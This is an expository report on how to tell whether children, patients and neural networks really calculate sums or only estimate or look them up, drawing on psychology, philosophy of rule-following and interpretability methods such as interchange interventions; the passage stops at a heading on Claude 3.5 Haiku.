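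A person can therefore do well on a multiple-choice test of addition without adding. To guard against this, Spelke and Tsivkin made each wrong answer to an ordinary sum in their first experiment differ from the right one by ten, so its last digit was correct and it was usually too close to the right answer for a rough estimate to decide between them. NAU could rule out 9 as the answer to 2 + 2, but not 3 or 5. He could have ruled those out with the odd–even rule, so he was presumably going by size alone.

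### Wrong answers that follow a procedure

A wrong answer can be better evidence of a procedure than a right one. In 1978 John Seely Brown and Richard Burton described many of the bugs, or faulty procedures, in children's subtraction, and wrote a program that imitated them so that teachers could practise diagnosing them. A common bug is to take the smaller digit from the larger in every column, whichever is on top. A child with this bug gets 34 for 53 − 27, because 7 − 3 is 4 and 5 − 2 is 3. The same child gets 57 − 23 right, because the larger digit is on top in both columns.

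A child with this bug who works out 500 − 198 gets 498, almost 200 more than the true answer of 302. Someone who estimates by rounding 198 to 200 gets 300, which is off by only 2. We can therefore tell little about how someone reached an answer from how far off it is. We can tell that the child followed a procedure because the same bug explains their other answers too.

Brain damage can produce the same bug in an adult. *The residual calculation abilities of a patient with severe aphasia* describes a woman who still understood numbers well and kept much of her ability to add and subtract, but could no longer borrow. She took the smaller digit from the larger instead. Her injury had apparently removed one step of the procedure and left the others working.

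Braithwaite and Siegler, in *A Unified Model of Arithmetic with Whole Numbers, Fractions, and Decimals*, go further and argue that most of children's wrong answers come from small deviations from correct procedures. Their model is a computer simulation that learns from 3,222 textbook problems. It stores procedures as rules, each with a condition for using it and an action to take. Braithwaite and Siegler made faulty rules by deleting part of a correct one. Deleting part of the condition makes the model apply a procedure where it doesn't belong (overgeneralization), while deleting part of the action makes it skip part of the procedure (omission).

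To add 5 + 3 by counting, the model sets a total to 5 and a counter to 0, then raises both by one until the counter reaches 3. One faulty rule raises the counter but not the total, which gives 7 if it happens once. Another raises the total but not the counter, which gives 9. When several rules fit the situation, the model chooses rule j with probability

P(j) = e^(gA_j) / Σ_k e^(gA_k)

where A_j measures how strongly past practice favours the rule and g measures how much that practice affects the choice. Braithwaite and Siegler gave their 1,000 simulated pupils values of g from 0.01 to 0.10. Suppose practice has given the correct rule a strength of 60 and a single faulty rule a strength of 20. A pupil with g = 0.10 chooses the faulty rule about 2% of the time, but a pupil with g = 0.01 chooses it about 40% of the time. Because the choice comes up again at every count, longer sums go wrong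 more often. For the first pupil, the chance of at least one slip is about 5% on 5 + 3 and 14% on 9 + 8.

The simulated pupils got 92.5% of one-digit additions right at the end of first grade and 98.3% at the end of sixth. Like children's errors, theirs came from miscounting and from remembering earlier mistakes. Braithwaite and Siegler left estimation and any sense of quantity out of the model, so it shows that wrong answers close to the truth, such as 5 + 3 = 9, need not come from estimation, but it cannot show how often they do. The model also shows that a faulty procedure need not produce consistent errors. A pupil who picks a faulty rule 40% of the time will look erratic, and a teacher may mistake this for guessing.

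### Five tests for people and for networks

These studies, together with those on children's counting, suggest five tests of whether someone has calculated an answer or estimated it. Researchers already probe networks and ablate parts of them, but using the five tests together as a standard for networks is this report's own proposal.

| Test | Sign of a procedure in a person | Counterpart in a network |
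|---|---|---|
| Error pattern | One faulty step predicts which problems go wrong and what the wrong answers are | The same, over thousands of sums |
| Effort | Answers take longer when the procedure has more steps | The right answer appears in a later layer, or the model writes more tokens before answering |
| Selective damage | An injury removes one step and spares the rest | Ablating one part disrupts one step, such as carrying, and spares the rest |
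| Transfer | Practice on some problems helps with others that need the same steps | Training on some sums improves answers to others that were not in the training data |
| Intermediate results | The result of one step is available to another | Changing an internal carry changes the answer as column addition predicts |

The error-pattern test comes from Brown and Burton's bugs, and it needs only a network's answers. If a network's wrong sums are all exactly ten too low, and all need a carry from the ones to the tens, it is probably adding by columns and dropping carries. But different methods can produce the same error. A child may say that 5 + 3 is 9 because they miscounted, remembered an earlier miscount, or guessed. A very accurate network also makes too few errors to show a pattern. And like the man who said "eight" for 4 + 5, it might have the right result internally but give the wrong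 answer.

Effort is the hardest of the five to apply to a neural network. Groen could use children's response times because each extra count added time, but a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so response time has no direct counterpart within it. Baeumel and colleagues recorded the layer at which the right answer comes to rank first. This could serve as a loose substitute, but a layer does many things in parallel and may finish a long calculation as soon as a short one. Counting the tokens a model writes has a different problem, since the written steps may not be the ones that produced the answer. The test is ambiguous even in people, as the long dispute over 3 + 2 shows.

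Networks are better subjects than patients for studying selective damage. Lemer and colleagues had to work with the injuries their patients already had, whereas a researcher can remove one part of a network, restore it, remove another, and compare each result with the intact network. But the objection to NAU's case applies here too. If removing a part spoils exact answers and leaves approximate ones intact, exact calculation may simply be more fragile. A convincing result would also require finding a second part whose removal spoils approximate answers and leaves exact ones intact. Even then, other parts may compensate for the missing one and hide the effect of removing it.

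The evidence on transfer in people comes from Spelke and Tsivkin's study of bilinguals and Campbell and Chen's practice experiments. To test transfer in a network, researchers could use sums left out of its training, or familiar sums written in number words instead of digits. Because estimates also transfer, they need to score exact answers separately from near misses. They also need to know which problems were in the training data, which is difficult when that data is a large part of the internet.

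The test of intermediate results takes its standard from Cheng and Kibbe. In a network, researchers can alter the intermediate result directly. For example, 23 + 64 is 87 and needs no carry. If researchers find the activity that represents the carry in 27 + 64 and put it in place of the corresponding activity in 23 + 64, a network that adds by columns should answer 97. Unlike a probe, this interchange intervention shows whether the network uses the carry. But researchers have to guess the procedure before they can test for it. If the network gives an answer other than 97, it may have no procedure, or one that nobody has thought of.

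## The view that computing requires getting every input right

On the strictest view, a system computes sums if and only if it gets every sum right. Researchers can apply this standard using only a network's answers, without the access to its internal activity that they would need to swap one carry for another.

The case for this view starts from the fact that addition pairs any two numbers with exactly one total. A system that consistently gives a different total for even one pair is therefore following some other rule, however often that rule agrees with addition. Suppose someone adds by columns but decides whether to carry into a column by looking only at the two digits in the column to its right. They get 27 + 64 right. On 27 + 74, they carry the 1 from 7 + 4 but miss that it brings 2 + 7 up to ten, so they write 01 instead of 101. This person gets 95.5% of all sums of numbers up to 99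 right but only about 40% of sums of twenty-digit numbers, so it would be misleading to say that they know 95.5% of addition.

In the strictest version of this argument, Wei argues that a child who understands addition doesn't occasionally say that 2 + 2 is 5, and that a model that makes such errors doesn't understand addition at all. On this account, any accuracy below 100% proves that the model has learned a statistical pattern that happens to match the right answers in its training data. A model has learned the rule only if it answers correctly for every input and in every setting, including numbers far longer than those in training.

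### A system that added million-bit numbers

Wei built a small network to meet this standard for adding binary numbers. It consists of a row of cells, one for each binary digit, or bit. Every cell uses the same rule to update its state repeatedly, based on its own state and its neighbours'. After each update, the cell snaps to one of a few allowed states, which stops small numerical errors from building up. The network finishes when the cells stop changing. It has only 99 adjustable numbers, and Wei trained it for about 24 seconds on 16-bit numbers. In tests on numbers of up to a million bits, it got every sum right.

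The network also took more rounds of updates on harder sums. Adding two random million-bit numbers took 22 rounds, because carries in random sums rarely travel far. Adding 1 to a string of a million ones took 1,000,001 rounds, because the carry had to cross the whole number. By the effort test, this is good evidence that the network follows a procedure. A transformer with a fixed number of layers could not vary its number of steps this way in a single forward pass.

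However, Wei trained the network on the correct next state for each local situation, so it copied a rule he already knew rather than discovering one from examples of sums. The tests also can't show that it gets every sum right, because there are 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ pairs of million-bit numbers. The network's design is a better reason for confidence than its test score. It has so few states and neighbours that someone could check every local situation a cell can meet and prove, from how the network works, that it produces the right sum at any length.

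### Letters for digits, and sums in reverse

Yan, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?*, tested nearly 40 language models, released between 2023 and early 2025, on sums of numbers with up to 20 digits. They reasoned that a model that knows the rule for addition should add as accurately with unfamiliar symbols as with digits, and should get the same total whichever number comes first.

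The symbol test replaced the digits with letters. In one version, 27 + 64 becomes ay + eh, and the answer is cd. The prompt gave the sums of single letters (such as y + h = dd), explained how to add by columns and carry, and worked through two examples. The models could write out their steps on this test and on ordinary sums.

| Model | Released | Correct in digits | Correct in letters |
|---|---|---|---|
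| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2024 | 99.8% | 7.5% |
| GPT-4o | 2024 | 93.4% | 9.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2024 | 98.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 79.6% | 4.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 2025 | 74.2% | 27.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2025 | 99.2% | 56.0% |

Yan and colleagues conclude that the models match patterns and have not learned the rule. Their summary gives the letter scores as 7.5% or less, but several models in their results scored higher. The two highest letter scores in the table belong to models trained to reason at length before answering. Most models of late 2026 do this, so we probably can't infer much about them from the results. Nobody seems to have published the same test on those models. *Semantic Deception* (2025) describes a similar test for reasoning models, but its prompts include a dictionary from the invented symbols to ordinary digits, so a model can translate the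 sum and then add as usual.

A low score in letters is also weaker evidence than it looks. A pocket calculator would get every letter sum wrong, and it certainly adds. Long sums also magnify small slips: someone who gets each column right 84% of the time will get only about 7% of fifteen-digit sums right. The letter scores did fall fairly steadily as the numbers got longer, and Yan and colleagues concede that this looks more like a procedure under strain than the digit scores do. In digits, they report, many models got worse between four and six digits and then better again between eight and ten, which a constant chance of a slip in each column cannot explain. (Their detailed figures for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, show no such recovery. It scored 95% at four digits, 84% at eight and 79% at ten.)

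Training is a more direct test of whether skill at addition transfers from one notation to another. When Yan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on sums written in digits, its score rose from 83% to 97% in digits but fell from 0.6% to zero in letters. Training it on letters instead gave 31% in letters and zero in digits, perhaps because it then answered everything in letters.

To test whether the order of the numbers affects a model's answer, Yan and colleagues gave seven Llama and Qwen models 50,000 pairs of numbers in both orders. Random errors alone can produce many mismatches, since a system that slips on 10% of sums will get one order right and the other wrong in 18% of pairs. A stricter count included only pairs that mismatched in all ten attempts, which random slips would almost never produce. Llama 3.3 70B had 1,771 such pairs (3.5%) and Qwen2.5-72B had 25. Llama's answers clearly depended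 on which number came first, so it wasn't using correct column addition with occasional slips, although it could have been using a faulty procedure. Even a model with no mismatches might not be using column addition, because looking up sums in a complete table or rounding to the nearest ten also gives the same answer in either order.

Explaining the rule to the models mostly made them worse. Qwen2.5-7B's score for handling carries, as judged by another language model, fell from 74% to an average of 45% across three prompts that spelled out column addition. Yan and colleagues think the instructions interfered with memorized patterns. But they tried this on only six fairly small models, which may perform poorly on long prompts in general, and one of the three prompts raised Llama 3.2 11B's score from 17% to 20%.

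### Knowing a rule and performing it

If being able to add requires getting every sum right, hardly anyone can add. Adults forget to carry digits, and nobody could add a pair of million-digit numbers by hand without a mistake. A calculator with an eight-digit display can't show the answer to 99,999,999 + 1. To avoid saying that people and calculators can't add, a defender of this standard has to separate competence (what a system's method would produce if nothing interfered) from performance (what the system actually does).

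The distinction is familiar from linguistics. Noam Chomsky held that people have the capacity to understand sentences of any length, and that only limits such as distraction, memory and lifespan prevent them from doing so. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block accepted that idealization but pointed out that it requires a theory of how the mind works inside, because saying what someone could do with unlimited memory means distinguishing their memory from the rest of their mind. The same is true of addition. If computing sums means having a method that would always be right without interference, then we can't tell from a system's answers alone whether it computes them, because we also have to decide which errors to attribute to interference.

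That decision can be too generous. For instance, one could claim that the person who looks only one column to the right knows how to add, but suffers interference whenever a column's digits sum to nine and a carry arrives. Such a claim is more credible if someone can describe the interference without listing the sums that go wrong, and if removing it produces the right answers. A calculator with a bigger display, for example, gets 99,999,999 + 1 right. For a language model, possible sources of interference include the randomness with which it picks tokens and the limited number of layers in each pass. Researchers can test the first by turning off the randomness and the second by letting the model write out more steps.

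### A table can pass the test

Block is best known for an argument that correct behaviour isn't enough for intelligence. Two people could type only finitely many different conversations in an hour. In his thought experiment, a team of programmers lists every one in which one side's replies are sensible. A machine then searches the list for a conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types the next line. It could reply sensibly for an hour on any topic, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

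For addition, the machine is much simpler. A complete table of sums up to some size gives the right answer to every sum in its range. If the strict view requires right answers to all sums, however large, then no finite table, real calculator or person computes addition. If it requires them only up to some size, a table counts as computing addition, although few people would say that someone reading from a table is adding.

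The computer scientist Hector Levesque, in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* (2009), replied that such tables soon become impossible. He imagined a person in a room who can't add and is given lists of twenty ten-digit numbers to sum. A book with the answer to every possible list would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, far more than the number of atoms in the universe. A pamphlet could instead contain the hundred sums of two single digits and instructions for working through the columns. Levesque argues that a person who memorizes the pamphlet has really learned to add, even if they have never heard of addition.

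Levesque accepts the use of tables as part of adding. If someone stored the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers and used that table repeatedly to add a list of twenty such numbers, he would call this adding in base ten billion. But he wouldn't call it adding if the task were to add just two ten-digit numbers, because a single lookup would give the answer. The table would have 10²⁰ entries, which he put at the limit of what anyone could build.

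Block had already considered the objection about size. He was attacking a definition of intelligence, so he needed only a machine that was logically possible. This reply works for definitions, so computing can't consist in giving right answers. Levesque's point still matters for real systems, which have limited storage. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* makes a similar argument with a hundred tests, each with an input and an output a billion bits long. Storing the tests in a plain table takes at least 200 billion bits, so a much shorter program that passes them must be doing something other than looking up answers in such a table.

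The same reasoning applies to Yan and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, which has about seven billion weights and got 58% of the twenty-digit sums right. The sums were drawn from more than 10³⁷ possible pairs, so the model can't have been looking up whole answers. A score that counts as failure on the strict view is enough to rule out a full table, though the model may still have used small tables or heuristics for parts of each sum.

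### Which rule the answers follow

A system that doesn't use a table may still be following a rule other than addition. *Language Models, Arithmetic, and Rule-following* (2025) gives the example of a child who continues the series 1, 3, 5, 7 with 111. She is listing the solutions of (x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 5)(x − 7)(x − 111) = 0, the first four of which are also the first four odd numbers. Kripke's quus similarly matches plus when both numbers are below 57.

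Kripke imagined a sceptic who asks what fact about a person makes it true that they have always meant plus and not quus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains that the sceptic allows the person perfect memory and full knowledge of their own mind and behaviour. Citing a rule they learned doesn't help, because they could have understood that rule in a deviant way too. How they are disposed to answer doesn't settle it either, because some numbers are too large for anyone to take in, so nobody is disposed to add them, and people are also disposed to make mistakes. If dispositions fixed the meaning, someone who regularly answers 28 to 19 + 19 would be correctly performing a different operation, one without carrying.

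Simon Blackburn replies to the problem of large numbers by arguing that a disposition can cover cases no one will ever test. A glass is disposed to break if struck near Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before it got there. Similarly, a person may be disposed to repeat the same steps on numbers they will never encounter. Paul Boghossian objects that the glass could break there without changing first, whereas a person would need something like a brain the size of the universe to add the largest numbers. Jared Warren tried to deal with mistakes by counting only the answers people give when they are clear-headed. But a clear-headed person who always gives the true sum might mean some other operation and be getting it wrong, and it is hard to rule this out without assuming that they mean addition.

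David Lewis accepted the obvious answer, that adding carries on in the same way when the numbers get big and "quadding" does not. James Shaw similarly argues that people mean addition because it is the most regular and uniform way of continuing from their clearly correct answers. *Filter Equivariant Functions* (2025) develops a related mathematical idea for operations on lists, using symmetries to characterise the consistent ways of extending an operation to longer lists. Boghossian doubts that Lewis's notion of naturalness, which was meant for properties such as electric charge, applies to mathematical functions.

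Whether a neural network carries on in the same way, though, has to be checked, because training may produce a method that changes at the length where the examples stopped. He and Wu's learner, which stored each symbol by its position, is an example. Researchers test for such a change with longer inputs. Wei's network is unlikely to change in this way, because the cell for the seventeenth bit uses the same rule as the other sixteen.

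Knowing a network's mechanism wouldn't satisfy Kripke's sceptic, who also rejects the suggestion that a person means plus because they work like an adding machine. Machines break down, and calling an answer a malfunction requires already knowing what the machine was supposed to compute. A calculator's designer can tell us that, but nobody designed the method a language model uses to add. Still, we can predict how a network will answer 68 + 57, and find out whether it is reliable, without settling what the plus sign means for the network.

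### What a record of answers can rule out

A tester can rule out particular alternatives to addition by choosing the right sums. A correct answer to 68 + 57 rules out Kripke's original quus, 27 + 64 rules out column addition without carrying, and 27 + 74 rules out the method that looks only one column to the right. A wrong answer that persists over repeated attempts shows that the network isn't doing column addition correctly on that sum. But infinitely many other rules fit any finite record of right answers.

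Random tests can also show that a network rarely goes wrong. If it gets 10,000 randomly chosen sums right, its error rate on sums chosen the same way is very likely below 0.03%. But it could still fail on rare kinds of sum. A carry passes through a column only if the two digits there add up to nine, which happens one time in ten, so fewer than one random sum in ten billion sends a carry through ten given columns in a row. A network could get all of these sums wrong and still pass almost any random test that people are likely to run. Testers can include such sums on purpose, as Wei did with his string of ones, but only if they have thought of that kind of failure. To find failures they haven't thought of, they need to know something about how the network gets its answers.

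## The view that computing requires internal steps that match an algorithm

A complete table of sums and a person adding by columns both give 91 for 27 + 64, but only the person carries a 1. On the second view of computing, a network adds by columns if its internal states match the steps of column addition. It is hard to say what counts as a match, because under a loose enough standard any system matches any algorithm.

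### A rock that carries the 1

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, an abstract machine that moves between a limited number of states by fixed rules. Chalmers (1996) explains the argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*. A rock is never in the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep altering it slightly. Take a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. Putnam follows the rock for seven minutes, groups together all the states it passes through in the odd-numbered minutes, and calls that group A. He calls the group from the even-numbered minutes B. With these labels the rock goes through ABABABA, just as the machine does.

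Someone could do the same with a sum. They could label the rock's states in the first minute "7 + 4 = 11", those in the second "carry 1", and those in the third "2 + 6 + 1 = 9". Under these labels, the rock goes through the steps of column addition, although the person who chose the labels did all the arithmetic.

Chalmers objects that the labels fit only what actually happened in those few minutes. A rule such as "A leads to B" also covers what would have happened in other circumstances. If a state of the rock is really a carry, it should lead to the right next state however the rock came to be in it, and the rock should go through different steps if the numbers were 34 and 54. Nothing about the rock makes either of these true.

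This requirement is easier to meet than it looks. For machines that take no input, Chalmers shows that an object needs only a clock, which steps reliably through a sequence, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. For machines with input, the object must also give the right outputs and keep a record of all its inputs. Each history of inputs then leaves it in a different state, so someone can label the states to fit any automaton with the same inputs and outputs. For example, a device that always outputs zero, if it has a dial and a record of its inputs, implements a machine that checks whether each number is prime and then outputs zero regardless of the result. By the same reasoning, an adding machine with these two extra parts would implement every method of adding that an automaton can carry out.

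Chalmers solves this by requiring the states to have parts. In his combinatorial-state automaton, a state is a list of components, each corresponding to a separate region of the physical system. For column addition, one component might hold the ones digit, another the carry and a third the tens digit. The components must be able to vary independently, and a change in one must affect the others as the algorithm specifies. A plain record of inputs and a table of whole answers both fail this test because neither has a part that someone could switch from "carry" to "no carry" while leaving the digits alone.

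The stricter definition rules out rocks, but perhaps not every unwanted case. Shagrir (2012) argues in *Computation, implementation, cognition* that theories designed to block Putnam's conclusion are still compatible with a weaker version of it.

### The same result under matching changes

Geiger, Harding and Icard make the requirement of matching causal structure more precise. They describe both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with rules for how each depends on others. For two-digit column addition, the algorithm's model could contain the four digits of the problem, a carry that is either 1 or 0, and the digits of the answer. An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, regardless of its usual causes, and lets the variables that depend on it update as normal.

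Call the network L, for low-level, and the algorithm H, for high-level. Running a model means working out the values of all its variables. The account needs two translations: τ (tau) turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, and ω (omega) turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues then require that

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

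for every intervention i that ω covers. On the left, a researcher changes the network, runs it and translates the result. On the right, they translate the change, make it in the algorithm and run that. The two must agree.

*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone does not show where in the network each of the algorithm's variables is. To locate them, researchers also need to divide the network's variables into groups, one for each variable in the algorithm and one for the rest. Geiger and colleagues give the example of a small hand-built network in which one neuron computes x₁ − x₂, another computes x₂ − x₁, and both turn negative results into zero. Both neurons are at zero only when x₁ and x₂ are equal, so the pair corresponds to the variable "these two are the same", although neither neuron does so alone.

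Training rarely produces anything so tidy. A trained network usually spreads each piece of information over many neurons and uses each neuron for several purposes. Suppose an invented network stores the total of the tens digits, t, and the carry, c, in two neurons like this:

n₁ = t + 3c

n₂ = t − 3c

For 27 + 64, t is 8 and c is 1, so the neurons hold 11 and 5. The carry is a sixth of the difference between these values, and neither neuron holds it alone. Geiger and colleagues therefore let researchers redescribe the network's state in new coordinates, as long as the redescription is reversible. On their account, a network implements an algorithm if its variables, after some permitted redescription, fall into groups that match the algorithm's variables. They do not settle which redescriptions to permit, and most of the later dispute is about this.

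### Swapping one carry for another

The standard test for such a match is an interchange intervention. To test for a carry, a researcher can take the "no carry" state from a run on 18 + 11, where the ones digits sum to only 9, and put it into a run on 27 + 64. The ones digit should stay at 1, but the tens digit should become 2 + 6 + 0 = 8, so a network that carries should answer 81 instead of 91.

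The researcher has to replace the carry and nothing else. The invented network shows what happens otherwise, if we assume that it keeps the ones digit elsewhere and works out the tens digit as t + c:

| Put in from 18 + 11 | n₁ | n₂ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11 | 5 | 91 |
| Both neurons | 2 | 2 | 21 |
| The first neuron only | 2 | 5 | 31 |
| The carry only | 8 | 8 | 81 |

Replacing both neurons also brings in the other sum's tens. Replacing only the first produces a total of 3.5 and a carry of −0.5, which no real sum would give. Only the last swap produces the answer that column addition predicts. A fair test also includes swaps that should have no effect. Putting the carry from 38 + 25 into 27 + 64 should leave the answer at 91, because both sums carry.

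In a real network nobody knows in advance which combination of neurons to swap. In 2024 Geiger and four colleagues published a method of finding it, called distributed alignment search. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works. Researchers first choose an algorithm, one of its variables, and a place in the network to look. In the simplest case they look for a single direction v in the space of possible states. If h_base is the network's state on 27 + 64 and h_source is its state on 18 + 11, the swap is

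h_new = h_base + ⟨v, h_source − h_base⟩ v

where v has length one and the angle brackets measure how far apart the two states are along v. The swap closes that gap and leaves everything at right angles to v as it was. In the invented network, v is the direction in which n₁ falls as fast as n₂ rises.

The search starts with a random direction v. For thousands of pairs of sums, it makes the swap, lets the network finish, and compares the output with what the algorithm would give. It then adjusts v to bring the outputs closer to the algorithm's, without changing the network's weights. Researchers then test v on pairs not used in the search. The proportion of outputs that match the algorithm's is the interchange intervention accuracy.

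The method worked well on a task that psychologists use with children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or differ in both. An obvious algorithm compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Geiger and his co-authors found no groups of neurons in their trained network that matched these steps, but they did find matches after rotating the coordinates of a layer.

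### When the map does the computing

A rotation can find a variable only if the network stores it along straight directions, and some networks may not. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes a competition to locate such variables in language models, in which methods that used non-linear functions did substantially better. This result does not by itself mean that researchers should permit whatever map gives the best match.

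Sutter and colleagues prove that the test is empty if there is no limit on the map, because any algorithm for a task then matches any network that solves it. The proof relies on fairly mild assumptions. The possible inputs must form a list, even if an endless one. Different inputs must produce different states in every layer, so that the network never loses information about its input. For each possible output, every layer must have some state that leads to it. The network must be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

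The example of 27 + 64 shows roughly why this works. Suppose a network simply looks up the answer in a table. Its state still identifies which sum it was given, whether 27 + 64 or 18 + 11. A flexible enough map can determine from the 18 + 11 state that there is no carry, combine this with the 27 + 64 state, and convert the result into a state that leads to 81, such as the network's state on 40 + 41. The network then answers 81, just as a network with an internal carry step would. But the map supplied the carry step, much as Putnam's labels supplied the computation attributed to the rock.

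Sutter and colleagues showed in experiments that computers can find such maps. They tested Pythia, a family of open language models, on sentences in which one of two people gives something to the other and the model has to complete the sentence with the right name. Their algorithm had a variable for the order in which the names appeared. With a non-linear map, it matched untrained models, whose weights were random, with 100% interchange intervention accuracy. It could also be matched to the two smallest trained models, which had never learned the task.

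Flexible maps can also hide differences between layers that simpler maps reveal. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations gave much lower accuracy in the third layer than in earlier ones, which suggests that the separate comparisons were no longer easy to find there. Non-linear maps gave nearly perfect accuracy in every layer.

The theorem establishes only that a map exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples or that it will work on new ones. The non-linear map failed on test sentences containing names that had not appeared during the search. Rotations also tracked the model's ability more closely, approaching a perfect match only once training was complete, but they sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers have to decide case by case how flexible a map to allow, and that there is no principled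 way to balance a map's accuracy against its complexity.

### A false carry in Llama

Restricting researchers to simple maps blocks the theorem but doesn't prevent all false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a false match for carrying.

Their idea can be illustrated with another invented network, one that gets its answers from a table and never carries. One of its neurons, d, happens to be at +1 when the ones digits sum to ten or more and at −1 when they don't, but no later layer uses it. Another neuron, s, has nothing to do with the ones digits and stays at 0 on ordinary sums. If a researcher lowers it by 4, the answer comes out ten too small. A swap with a general linear map has the form

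h_new = h_base + ⟨r, h_source − h_base⟩ w

The map reads a difference along one direction, r, and writes it into another, w. The value of d falls by 2 from 27 + 64 to 18 + 11. If the map reads this difference and writes twice as much into s, then s falls by 4 and the network outputs 81. The swap passes the carry test by connecting two neurons that are not connected in the network. Sutter, Yao and colleagues call the result a "parasite feature".

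With a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, so the swap can't amplify what it reads. In this example, it could lower s by at most 1, which isn't enough. Rotations can produce parasite features too, but only under stricter conditions. For general linear maps, *Parasite Features* proves that a false match exists whenever one direction separates the two kinds of input cleanly enough and another controls the output.

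*MIB* (2025), a set of standard tests for methods of looking inside language models, includes the hypothesis that models add two-digit numbers with a carry variable, though it acknowledges that they may not have one. Searches with rotations had failed to find one in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta that gets more than 99% of these sums right. Sutter, Yao and colleagues made the map only slightly more flexible by letting it stretch or mix two of the coordinates after rotating them all. In layer 20, where the new map worked best, it made the swap succeed on sums not used in the search.

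They then tested in three ways whether the model used what they had found. First, they moved the model's state around in the plane of those two coordinates and recorded how the answer changed. Moving it along the direction that separated sums that carry from sums that don't left the answer unchanged, while moving it at right angles to that direction raised or lowered the answer by ten. For comparison, they mapped a feature that the model should use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Sentences with singular subjects already lay in the region that produced singular verbs, and sentences with plural subjects in the region that produced plural verbs.

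Next, they searched for maps that use the same "carry" information to change the answer by an amount other than ten. Nothing in column addition would make a carry change an answer by 3 or 7, yet for every number from 1 to 9 they found a map that worked at least 96.6% of the time. Maps this flexible would probably have passed the test for ten whether or not the model carried.

Finally, they removed the two coordinates altogether. Accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random coordinates instead left it at 99.12% on average, give or take 0.13 points. The loss was slightly larger than random removals caused, but far smaller than we would expect if the model depended on this variable. About 45% of two-digit sums need a carry from the ones to the tens, and a model that never made that carry would get all of them wrong.

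These results remove the reason for thinking that the swap had found Llama's carry, but they don't prove that Llama has none. The clean separation in layer 20 means that the layer contains information about whether the ones digits reach ten, though this experiment gives no evidence that the model uses it. The model might hold another copy elsewhere, or have used the carry in an earlier layer. It might also represent the carry in a non-linear form, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues acknowledge. The small drop in accuracy is strong but not conclusive evidence that the part was unused, since other parts may have compensated. The failure of this particular carry also doesn't refute other researchers' reports that Llama uses a base-ten addition mechanism in more than one kind of task.

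### Replies, and what a real carry should pass

Part of this dispute goes back to 2024, when Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described "interpretability illusions", in which a swap works by activating a direction that is normally dormant. Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that a swap is not false merely because it involves directions that later layers don't use. A network's genuine representation of something may lie partly along directions that later layers use and partly along ones they don't. The carry in the first invented network was likewise a genuine representation, even though it was a mixture of two neurons.

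*Parasite Features* answers that the fault lies in joining two directions that are causally unrelated in the network. This is convincing for another of its examples, in which a map made the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, because English has no such rule. Addition is less straightforward because a carry does make an answer ten larger. The two directions are therefore related in meaning, and only evidence about this model can show that they are unrelated inside it. The paper acknowledges that causal independence within a network is hard to define.

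Geiger and colleagues describe the theorem about non-linear maps as a stronger version of Putnam's argument and are inclined to accept its conclusion. Their definition of implementation requires only that a researcher can make the network respond to changes just as the algorithm would, which is possible even with a contrived map. But they deny that every such implementation explains the network's behaviour.

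They want more from an explanation partly because researchers want to know what a system will do on untested inputs and after further training. No list of tests can cover an open-ended task like "judging sameness." Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can compare the two results. If the child has learned the general algorithm, they should also succeed when arrows replace the faces, as long as they can tell up from down. If they fail, the algorithm didn't describe what they had learned. An explanation of this kind is useful only if the system can feed new inputs into the same steps, and a map that doesn't reflect how the system works gives no reason to expect that it can. Geiger and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Jing Huang and others in which variables located with linear maps helped predict how models behaved on altered versions of a task.

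So anyone who claims to have found a carry through a successful swap should also remove the supposed carry and check whether only the sums that need one go wrong. As a baseline, they should remove random parts of the same size. Because networks can compensate for a missing part, it would also help to remove the carry from several layers at once.

They should also test the map in cases where it should fail. If the same kind of map also finds a carry in a network with random weights, or makes a carry change the answer by 3 instead of 10, its success on the real network is very weak evidence that the network carries. A simpler map that succeeds only where it should is better evidence, even if it is less accurate.

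The swap should also work on inputs unlike those used to find it, such as numbers left out of the search or sums written in words. Testing it on such inputs would expose a map that has only memorized what to do with particular inputs, like the one that failed on new names. The other checks are still needed because this test might not expose a parasite feature. The false carry in Llama, for example, worked on new pairs of sums.

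An internal state that really represents the carry may still fail some swaps. Suppose a network follows column addition on nearly every sum, but on a few it registers "no carry" when it should register a carry. Strictly, it implements a slightly different algorithm that includes these mistakes as rules. Geiger and colleagues suggest that column addition, the simpler algorithm, may nevertheless explain more. Only column addition lets us say that the network got those few sums wrong because it misrepresented the carry. But describing the network this way means accepting that it can implement an algorithm approximately.

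## The view that computing comes in mixtures and degrees

If a network can implement column addition approximately, it could also use column addition for some sums and a different method for the rest. People mix methods too, and nobody concludes that they can't add. On the third view of computing, the same reasoning applies to networks, so finding a table or an estimate inside one does not show that it fails to compute. The useful questions are which method the network uses for which sums, or for which part of a sum, and what happens to the answer when one method fails.

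### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

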